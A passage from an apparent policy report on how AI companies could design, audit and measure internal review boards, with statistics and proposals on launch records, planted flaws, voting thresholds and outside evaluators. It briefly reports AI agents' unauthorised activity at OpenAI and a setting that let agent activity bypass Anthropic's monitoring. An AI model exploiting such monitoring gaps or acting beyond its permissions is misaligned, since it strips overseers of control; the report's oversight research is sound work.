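The comparison with the United States also misses the decisions that matter most for this report, which are those to delay or stop a release everywhere. If OpenAI postpones a model by a month worldwide, Europe gets it on the same day as America, and the data show no delay. If a company's safety group stops a model, there is no American release to compare with. The study can show how regulation affects where companies release models, but not how often internal reviewers stop a release.

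European rules also largely let the company decide when to first release a model. The Next Web notes that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

### Outside assessors and auditors

The US government is asking companies to let outsiders check their internal controls. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

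OpenAI had already begun something similar. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

Publication rules will matter a great deal. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it had the final say over the content of its own safety documents. Google DeepMind also reserved the final say over its documents. Such control needn't distort the findings, and METR has said that OpenAI's redactions to one METR report did not change the report's conclusions. But if a company did change a tester's conclusions, the tester might not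 be free to say so.

Auditors could also establish facts that outsiders can't, such as how often executives have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but they will need instructions to look for this. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to release a model against the group's advice, so an auditor who checks only whether the company followed the framework would have no violation to report if he did.

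## How to measure a review board's effect on deployment

A company can measure how often its AI review board changes what the company launches, as long as it starts keeping records before the board sees a product. This is narrower than measuring how well the board protects people. American research boards have reviewed studies for half a century, but nobody has a validated measure of how well they protect people, so an auditor cannot borrow one for AI review boards.

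### Why research boards have no proven measure

Most studies of ethics review have examined how it runs rather than what it achieves. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. Of these, 147 (74%) examined administrative processes and only seven (4%) examined research participants. None of the 198 was a controlled trial. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and concluded that people needed to be clearer about what they expect from ethics review, and that data on the risks participants actually experience would help.

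Nine of the 11 boards in GAO's sample collected data on their own performance, mostly the number and speed of reviews, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten tools for assessing boards, eight of which had no way to assess what happened to participants.

For the study *We Measure What We Can Measure*, Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues interviewed 20 review board directors about quality. The directors defined quality by what they already measured and were largely satisfied with that, according to Relias Media. Asked for its core elements, they mentioned staff qualifications, compliance and making research easier, but not participant protection or thoughtful review. Another 43 people, including investigators,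 patient advocates and research sponsors, struggled to define quality or suggest how to measure it.

How well boards protect people would be hard to measure even if every board tried. A harm that a board prevents never happens, so it can't appear in any record. Harms that do happen often go uncounted too. *Managing What You Can’t Measure* points out that no system records how often research harms people, and that attributing those harms to a board would be difficult even if one did.

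Factors other than ethics review also protect research participants. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the US health secretary, thinks the kinds of abuse that led to ethics review have become less common, but adds that better training for researchers and more openness in medicine may be responsible. It sees no easy way to tell how much of the improvement came from review without a randomised trial or something similar.

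The results of individual studies are also a poor guide to how well a board reviewed them, because chance affects whether anyone is harmed. In OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the summary of a public webinar, Luke Gelinas argues that participants may be harmed even after an excellent review, and may be unharmed after a terrible one. Gelinas chairs a board at Advarra, a commercial company, so he has an interest in how people judge boards, but he is right about this. Suppose a careless board approves a study with a 2% chance of seriously injuring each of its 20 participants. There is a two-in-three chance that nobody is seriously injured and the board's record stays clean.

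Speed is much easier to measure, but even measurements of speed can be misleading. Penn State University's staff got faster at processing applications, but then found that researchers had become slower at their part of the work.

### The response to the 2023 audit

In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department bring people together to examine ways of measuring how well boards protect participants, and adopt the suitable ones. GAO suggested peer audits of meetings and decisions, mock protocols, and surveys of board members, researchers and participants. According to *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (Fernandez Lynch, 2024), reports in 1998, 2001 and 2011 had already called for better ways to evaluate boards.

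The department held the discussions. SACHRP recommended relying on inspections, accreditation and training for now, and asked for grants to study better measures. It acknowledged that the current ones are only proxies for effectiveness. The 2024 webinar covered monitoring after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. GAO has since closed its recommendation as "implemented", although it noted that the department adopted no new approach.

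Some of the evidence presented at the webinar was weak. In a survey of accredited organisations, 73% of the 103 administrators who responded thought accreditation protected participants better. But another 150 did not respond, and people whose organisations have paid for accreditation are unlikely to say it doesn't help.

Since then, the agencies have done more to improve inspections than to measure effectiveness. In December 2025 the health department told GAO that it was developing better ways to choose which boards to inspect, but that staff cuts were slowing the work at OHRP. The FDA was exploring AI tools that might help it inspect more boards.

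Some experts would judge boards by their decisions instead of their results. Min-Fu Tsan, who studies how boards perform, would assess how well they apply the approval criteria in the federal rules. *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement* reports that only 20% of the 104 protocols in Lidz and colleagues' study of board meetings satisfied all eight criteria. Fernandez Lynch would judge whether a board's decision was reasonable, because the rules use words such as "equitable" that allow several acceptable answers. SACHRP listed reasonableness as a possible standard but warned that it would be very difficult to measure consistently.

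Both proposals are sensible ways to judge a board's reasoning, but neither measures whether the board affects the company's decisions, because management can ignore a reasonable opinion.

### Four records an AI company could keep

Comparing a product before and after review is easier at AI companies than at universities because engineers usually keep dated versions of designs and software. With four records, a company could estimate how many launches its board changed.

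Before submitting a product to the board, the team files a launch plan stating who will get it, what it will do, which safeguards it will have and when it will launch. The plan also lists any remaining checks and any discussion of cancelling the project. Nobody can edit it afterwards. The plan approximates what the team would have done without the board, since any later changes came after the board became involved. But a team may leave out a safeguard it always intended to add, so that it can offer it as a concession during the review.

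**Blind ratings.** Two people from outside the product team and the board compare the original plan with the version the board approved, without knowing which is which. They mark every material change and say which version they think is safer. Lisa Lee, who oversees research integrity at Virginia Tech, told Relias Media that research boards could be evaluated in a similar way. An evaluator would pick approved studies with a known risk and check what the board had asked the researchers to do about it. For example, if a questionnaire asked about suicidal thoughts, the board should have made sure that a trained professional was available. Ratings can separate changes like this from corrections to wording. However, raters may guess which version came later because it looks more polished, and they can only judge risks that appear in the documents.

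**Checks on the released product.** A change has no effect if it never reaches users. Someone outside the team should test the product at launch and again a few months later, because an update may remove a safeguard. Rachel Lally, who oversees Penn State's research boards, said in a webinar that monitoring studies after they are approved can probably help measure effectiveness, but that doing it well takes resources. A test that confirms only that a safeguard exists can mislead, because a warning on a settings page that nobody opens would pass.

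An **override register** lists every case in which management went ahead against the board's opinion, with the name of the person who decided and the reason. An empty register is hard to interpret, because management may respect the board's opinions or the board may avoid objecting to anything management really wants. The register also misses cases in which a team launches without meeting one of the board's conditions, even though management never formally rejected it.

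### An invented year with 200 launches

Suppose a company's board reviews 200 proposed launches in a year, asks for changes to 60 and refuses 10 others. The board could then state in its annual report that it affected 70 launches, or 35%.

The four records give a much lower figure. The raters find a material change in only 24 of the 60 products, and checks after release find 18 of those changes in the products customers use. The launch plans show that management was already cancelling three of the ten refused products, and the override register shows that it launched two others anyway. The remaining five refusals seem to have prevented launches.

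| | Launches | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Board asked for changes | 60 | 30% |
| Board refused | 10 | 5% |
| **Apparent effect** | **70** | **35%** |
| Material changes that shipped | 18 | 9% |
| Refusals that stopped a live project | 5 | 2.5% |
| **Measured effect** | **23** | **11.5%** |

The six material changes that never shipped were unrecorded overrides unless the board agreed to drop them. If it didn't agree, management went against the board on eight launches, not just the two in the register.

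The measured effect may still be too high. If the company's lawyers would have insisted on six of the 18 changes anyway, the board's effect falls to 17 launches, or 8.5%. The company might also have abandoned one of the five refused products even if the board had approved it. Nicholls and colleagues describe a study of the projects that one British research committee approved between 1970 and 1978, in which researchers later abandoned 20% of them. At that rate, one of the five products would not have launched.

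The figure may also be too low, because it omits what teams do in anticipation of a review. The board approved 130 launches without asking for changes. If teams had already made a material change to 15 of them because they expected the board to demand it, the total rises from 23 to 38, or 19% of the 200. Products that teams never proposed because they expected a refusal would not be among the 200. The figure also leaves out products that the board delayed but did not otherwise change.

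An earlier snapshot of each product, perhaps from the day the team got its budget, would reveal some of these effects. In the example of the insurer's fraud program, a January snapshot would show that the developers removed automatic rejection in February, but not why. If asked, they may prefer to say they were worried about customers rather than about the board.

Small differences in the measured effect between years can easily arise by chance, even if nothing about the board or the products has changed. If the measured effect is 11.5% of 200 launches, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so a fall to 9% the following year would be weak evidence that the board had lost influence.

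The percentage also counts every launch equally. A new safeguard in a chatbot with 50 million users may matter more than the other 22 changes and refusals combined, so the company should report how many people each change or refusal affected.

### Planted proposals

Records of what a board changed can't show which problems it missed. To find these, a company could submit proposals with known flaws to its board, as GAO did in its undercover test of commercial research boards. Jon Newlin, who helps run a research protection programme in New York, told Relias Media that such tests are cumbersome. But he suggested that institutions could run them if a few insiders knew about the plan and used the results only to improve the board's work.

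Suppose the AI board catches 14 of 20 planted flaws. Its observed detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%, so the board might miss more than half of such flaws or only about one in eight. With 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%, but a board with 200 real launches to review doesn't have time for 100 fake ones. The company could instead plant 20 a year for five years, although the board's members would probably change in the meantime.

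The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many serious flaws the board misses in real products. If each of the 34 launches it refused or materially changed had one serious flaw, and the board catches 70% of such flaws, then there were about 49 in total and it missed about 15. The interval around the detection rate gives a range of five to 40 missed flaws.

This calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones. Real flaws may well be harder to spot, because people at the company can only plant flaws they have already thought of.

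The company should plant sound proposals as well, since a board that objected to everything would catch all 20 flaws. Ideally, it would write each proposal twice, with and without the flaw, and send the two versions to different panels. If the panels object equally often to both versions, they are not detecting the flaw.

Board members who know about the tests may read every proposal more suspiciously, which would make a single test a poor guide to how the board normally works. But if the tests continue every year, the extra care becomes normal and may be the tests' main benefit.

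### Duplicate review

A company can also find out how much its board's decisions depend on which members review a launch. It could send 40 of the 200 launches, chosen at random, to a second panel that doesn't know what the first one decided.

Suppose each panel refuses or materially changes seven of the 40 launches, but only three of those launches are the same. The panels agree on whether to intervene in 32 of the 40 (80%), and the company might measure the same effect whichever panel it used. But more than half of the products that one panel stopped or changed would have gone through the other untouched. A board can therefore have a large effect even if its choice of which products to stop or change is fairly arbitrary.

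As with research committees, two panels can agree and both be wrong. They can also disagree without being careless. Laura Stark, who studied three research boards closely, told the webinar that boards that disagree are often each following their own past decisions consistently.

### A lottery for borderline cases

The best way to isolate a board's effect is to randomly choose which products get more review. The company would first score each proposal for risk. The riskiest would always get a full review and the safest a light one, while a lottery would decide for the rest. The company would then compare how often products in the two lottery groups changed materially between plan and release. Legal checks, market conditions and the engineers' skill should affect both groups about equally.

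Suppose the company has 60 borderline launches a year and assigns 30 to full review and 30 to light review. Nine products change materially with full review and three with light review. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about zero to 40. If the same rates continued for three years, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 31 points, which would be good evidence that full review changes more products.

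Showing that full review prevents harm would take far longer. If serious incidents followed 4% of launches after light review and 2% after full review, the company would need about 1,140 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 launches a year in each group, that would take 38 years. Companies could pool their results, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. In the meantime, material changes are a more practical measure, though they don't show whether the board made products safer.

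The timing of the lottery determines whether it captures the effect of teams expecting a full review. If teams learn the result only after submitting, both groups will have prepared for a possible full review, so comparing them will miss this effect. To measure it, the company could tell a random half of the teams at the start of a project which review they will get, and tell the rest after they submit. If full review makes a bigger difference among the teams told early, part of its effect probably comes from teams expecting it. None of the other methods can measure this nearly as well.

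The lottery can't show what would happen without a board, because even the light group gets some review. It also can't show how much full review helps with the riskiest products, since all of them get it. Reviewers must also be free to move an alarming product from light to full review. If they do this often, the two groups will receive similar treatment and the difference in their results will shrink, as it probably did in the largest hospital trial of ethics consultation. The company should count each product in the group it was first assigned to, or the light group will look safe only because reviewers have removed its worst products.

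When a company is unsure how much review a product needs, choosing between full and light review by lottery could show where full review is worth the time. This seems no worse than current practice, in which companies give many products a light review because somebody judged them low-risk, usually without testing that judgement. Some people will object to giving products less review by chance, and their objection would be strong if the company knew that full review made borderline products safer.

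### When boards work to the measure

A board judged by its refusals will refuse more products, and the easiest to refuse are those that nobody intends to launch. If the hypothetical board also refused 15 products that management was already cancelling, its refusals would rise from 10 to 25 and its apparent effect from 35% to 42.5%, but its measured effect would still be 23 launches.

A board judged by speed can approve products without reading them carefully, and one judged by the number of changes can ask for trivial ones. SACHRP compares this danger to schools teaching to the test at the expense of everything else. Fernandez Lynch says research boards already have an "audit culture" of ticking boxes and applying rules without thinking about the reasons for them. *Recommendations*, from AEREO, a research consortium she co-chairs, advises boards to comply with the rules but give priority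 to assessments closely tied to participants, such as whether they understood the study.

Review boards have a reason to be too strict even without a target for refusals. Fernandez Lynch notes that they are more likely to get into trouble for approving bad research than for blocking good research. An AI company's board may face the same pressure after a public scandal, though before one it is more likely to face pressure to approve. A company should therefore track the sound products its board blocks or delays as carefully as the flawed ones it approves.

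The measured effect is harder to inflate than a count of refusals, but it would also be a bad target because it can fall for a good reason. If it drops from 11.5% to 5% over three years, the board may have become timid, or teams may have learned what it wants and started building safer products. Proposals with planted flaws can help distinguish these explanations. If the board still catches 14 of 20 planted flaws and management still follows its advice, but the board finds fewer problems in real products, the products have probably improved.

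## Design choices for an AI review board

Nobody has tested one design of AI review board against another. A company setting up a board has to rely on argument, what happened at other companies, and evidence from hospitals and universities that may not apply to it.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give the fullest list of options in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They cover what the board should be responsible for (such as overseeing releases, advising the company's directors or giving whistleblowers someone to contact), whether it should be part of the company or a separate legal body, who should belong to it, how it should make decisions, and what money and information it needs. They reason about how each option would affect risk, but they collected no data on whether any option worked. They conclude that no single design suits every company.

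More detailed proposals appeared in autumn 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recommends that a named person answer for every major decision and that an independent supervisor be able to stop it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes that a separate fund choose and pay evaluators.

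The overlap between the proposals supports them less than it appears to. Reuel helped write both the 2023 paper and the one on embedded assessments. Three of the four people who wrote *Who Can Say No?* work on tools for reviewing decisions. *Who Can Say No?* also acknowledges that theory does not establish that its proposed measures will work.

The table grades the support for each design choice. No recommendation here has better support than case histories, which show only what happened at particular organisations. Stronger support would come from a trial that assigned designs at random or a comparison of similar companies with different designs.

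| Choice | Recommendation | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Written risk criteria that product teams can't waive | Case history | Time spent on harmless products |
| Timing | A short review of the plan and a full one before launch | Case history, with one hospital trial weakly against | Early plans change |
| Evidence | The same access as staff who assess the same risks | Case history | Leaks and staff time |
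| Appointment and pay | Outside appointment, one fixed term, money paid in advance | Case history | Few qualified people have no ties |
| Votes and ties | A minority can hold a launch briefly, and a majority of all members releases it | Argument only | Some harmless products wait |
| Default | No risky launch without an answer | Case history | Useful products wait |
| Override | Directors only, with published reasons | Argument only | Defensive decisions |
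| Checks after launch | People outside the product team, repeated after major updates | Case history | Permanent staff |

### Bringing products to the board

Microsoft has written criteria for reporting a project, while Meta's newer process relies largely on product teams to ask for a human reviewer. Written criteria seem safer, but nobody has compared the results.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether they can contest a decision. They would apply these criteria to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. For example, a company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and it may be that only the screening needs independent evaluation.

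Some events should also send a product back to the board for review. Charnock and colleagues list large gains in capability, new tools or permissions, changes to monitoring, and serious incidents. Many of these are visible only inside the company, so the board depends on the company to report them. The board could check decisions about which products are exempt by reviewing a few exempt products at random each month.

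The case for starting review early is that a finished product is hard to change. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking researchers to describe the effects of their work on society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that ethics advisers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. Because the research was already complete, the advisers could affect only what the conference published.

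Several of the practitioners Hadley and colleagues interviewed wanted boards involved from the planning stage. The San Francisco hospital trial of early ethics review is less encouraging, though it was too small to rule out a benefit. A sensible compromise is for the board to spend an hour on a one-page plan and do the full review when there is something to test, although some of those hours will be wasted on products the company never builds.

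The full review needs more than the product team's summary. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. When METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved, which limited what they could learn.

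Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing begins, evaluators write down their questions and the evidence they need, and that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a finding. This last rule may be the most useful, because if missing evidence holds up a launch, the company has a strong reason to supply it.

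Giving evaluators wide access makes leaks more likely and takes up engineers' time. Company laptops, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor would reduce the risk of leaks but take up more of the engineers' time.

### Members and money

Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason such as misconduct, never because of how the member decided a case. The Markingson case in Minnesota supports protecting members from pressure over their decisions, but it is only one case.

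Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is the best-known attempt to separate a board from the company that pays for it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must consent before a contract ends early. But the board needs more money from Meta to continue, so the company can still put financial pressure on it, though more slowly.

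Kalkar and colleagues prefer a fund that many companies must pay into, with a separate administrator who assigns and pays the evaluators. They compare the current system to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. A single company can't create such a fund, but it can pay several years in advance.

Members of the Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure salaries, which buy more of their time but also give them more to lose if they are not reappointed. They serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. A single, longer term would remove the incentive to please whoever decides on renewals.

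Suitable people will be hard to find whatever the terms, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. Charnock and colleagues therefore advise against excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier AI developer. They would instead have evaluators disclose their ties and manage the conflicts of interest.

### Votes, holds and overrides

Schuett and colleagues point out that a majority can mean most of the members or most of those present. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six. If seven attend, a majority of those present is four, and those four could approve a launch that the other six might have opposed. Requiring a majority of all members prevents this, but it gives every absence the same effect as a vote against.

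The board must also decide how many objections are enough to hold a launch. Suppose again that each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless product, but also a 50% chance of objecting to a seriously flawed one:

| Objections needed | Harmless products held | Flawed products held |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 99.9% |
| Three | 1% | 95% |
| Five | Less than 0.1% | 62% |

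With these numbers, requiring three objections for a hold works much better than requiring one or five, though the differences would be smaller on a real board, where members influence one another. A low threshold makes sense for a short hold, because a mistaken hold delays release by only a few days. The board could then meet again with more evidence, when six votes would release the product and a tie would keep the hold in place. Substitutes should vote in place of members who have a conflict of interest. Otherwise, those members' abstentions would count against the product.

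If a risky product can't launch until the board answers, the board could block it by doing nothing. Partly to prevent this, OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. But if a product can launch once a deadline passes, the company could send the board an incomplete file and wait. One solution is to give the board 20 working days, pause the deadline while it waits for evidence from the company, and send the decision to the directors if the board misses the deadline.

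The cases of Stanford and Axon support giving a review board the power to delay decisions. Stanford's panel could hold up researchers' grants, while Axon's advisers had no power to make the company wait for their report. The delays can be long, as the debate over Microsoft's voice software showed.

Someone must be able to overrule a mistaken ethics board. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's directors do so by the same majority the ethics board reached. If the ethics board voted 8–2 against a launch, at least 80% of the directors would have to support it, or eight on a board of nine. This stops a bare majority of directors from dismissing a nearly unanimous warning.

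Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording each decision, who made it and who challenged it before anyone acts on it. The public would see a summary naming anyone who overrode a warning. The supervisor would keep the technical evidence and the challengers' names confidential so that junior employees could object safely. Axon's reversal after nine advisers resigned suggests that publicity can work, but it was a single crisis and didn't test routine publication.

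Naming the people who make decisions can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers would judge a decision by the evidence available at the time and by whether the person answered the warning, not by its outcome. Written records also carry a legal risk, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

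### Checks after launch

Approval should apply only to the version and use that the board examined. Kalkar and colleagues would require another review when the company updates the model or uses it in a different setting, because either can change the risk.

Companies can also notice a warning sign without understanding it. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026, but an audit revealed its wider significance only in July. People outside the product team might have asked about it sooner. At Anthropic, METR discovered a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. This is good evidence that an outside check can lead to a repair, but it doesn't show that every check is worthwhile.

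Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work permanently at frontier AI developers, because systems there change too quickly for occasional visits. Evaluators who stay for years may become friendly with the staff they assess, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings. A company with less dangerous products could manage with scheduled checks and extra ones after major updates. The board should name who will test each of its conditions and when.

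### Inside reviewers and outside members

An outside board is harder to pressure, but it usually sees less and reacts more slowly. Suppose engineers discover on Monday that an AI customer service agent due to launch on Friday can issue refunds without approval. An inside reviewer can read the agent's logs that afternoon, but the manager who wants the launch may also influence her bonus. Outside members don't depend on that manager for pay, but they may not hear about the problem until customers do. The Oversight Board's rules call for eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones, except in an emergency.

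Outside review doesn't have to be slow, as the independent research boards in GAO's audit showed. A company can pay outside members to meet more often, but it's harder to give them an employee's knowledge of how its systems work.

A split arrangement is meant to provide both advantages. Internal reviewers examine the product and can delay its launch for three days. External members then meet, by video if necessary, to decide whether it may launch. If management disagrees, the directors must decide within a week.

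| | Inside board | Outside board | Split arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members who decide | Management | An outside panel or trust | An outside panel or trust |
| What those members see | Most internal systems | What the company sends | What inside reviewers find, and anything else they request |
| Fastest response | The same day | Days or weeks | The same day, for a short hold |
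| How management could weaken it | Pressure or replace members | Withhold evidence | Pressure the inside reviewers to stay quiet |

Suppose a company's products have 100 serious flaws. Inside reviewers notice 80, but management talks them out of half, so an inside board acts on 40. An outside board notices only 50 and acts on all of them. A split arrangement, in which inside reviewers report to outside members, could act on 80 if the reviewers pass on everything they find. If they pass on only half, it acts on 40, fewer than the outside board. Its value therefore depends on protecting the reviewers. The company should need the outside members' agreement to dismiss a reviewer. The outside members should also question reviewers without their managers present and choose some products to examine themselves.

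The full arrangement has partial precedents, but there is no evidence of how well it works. The governance framework *SCOR* (2025) cites the software company SAP, which has an external advisory board and an internal ethics committee, but does not report what either has changed. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar path for raising serious concerns, from a senior safety employee to the directors or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Kalkar and colleagues are more wary of placing evaluators inside companies, because they think it could let developers decide which questions the evaluators ask.

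Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to do it. The directors may also be a weak last resort, because they are responsible for the company's finances and may already have approved the launch plan. A route to the directors is of little use if they only receive information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), raters gave Anthropic 75% for having oversight bodies besides its directors, citing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the company did not need the Trust's consent to release a model.

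### Whether internal boards postpone regulation

Critics worry that a respectable board makes a company look safe and gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Prunkl and colleagues raised a related concern that impact statements could create a false sense of security if researchers left out or underestimated risks.

If companies can use voluntary review to gain legal protection or avoid stricter rules, the public could end up less protected than before. Some recent American laws and proposals make this worry more concrete, though they concern outside evaluators rather than internal boards. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn official recognition but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers companies that pass an evaluation some help with evidence in civil cases. A draft federal bill would combine licensed evaluators with limits on some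 state AI laws.

Law and internal review can do different jobs. Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, but that law concerns catastrophic risks, not whether a bank's lending tool is fair. An internal board could examine the tool's fairness before launch. A board's records would also give auditors something to check. American research boards already combine the two, since most sit inside institutions but get their power from federal rules.

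Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies begin with a contract, and they cite New York's clearing house as a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them. The law later took over this kind of supervision, and they don't consider a contract a substitute for law. A company that would lose years of work by obeying an order to stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere.

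Nobody has measured whether internal boards delay legislation. Four states passed laws on outside AI evaluation in 2026, although Virginia's only orders a study. Several large developers already had internal review by then, so it didn't prevent those laws, but they might have come sooner or been stricter without it. A company that wants to answer the critics can open its board's records to regulators and support a law that would stop management from abolishing the board.
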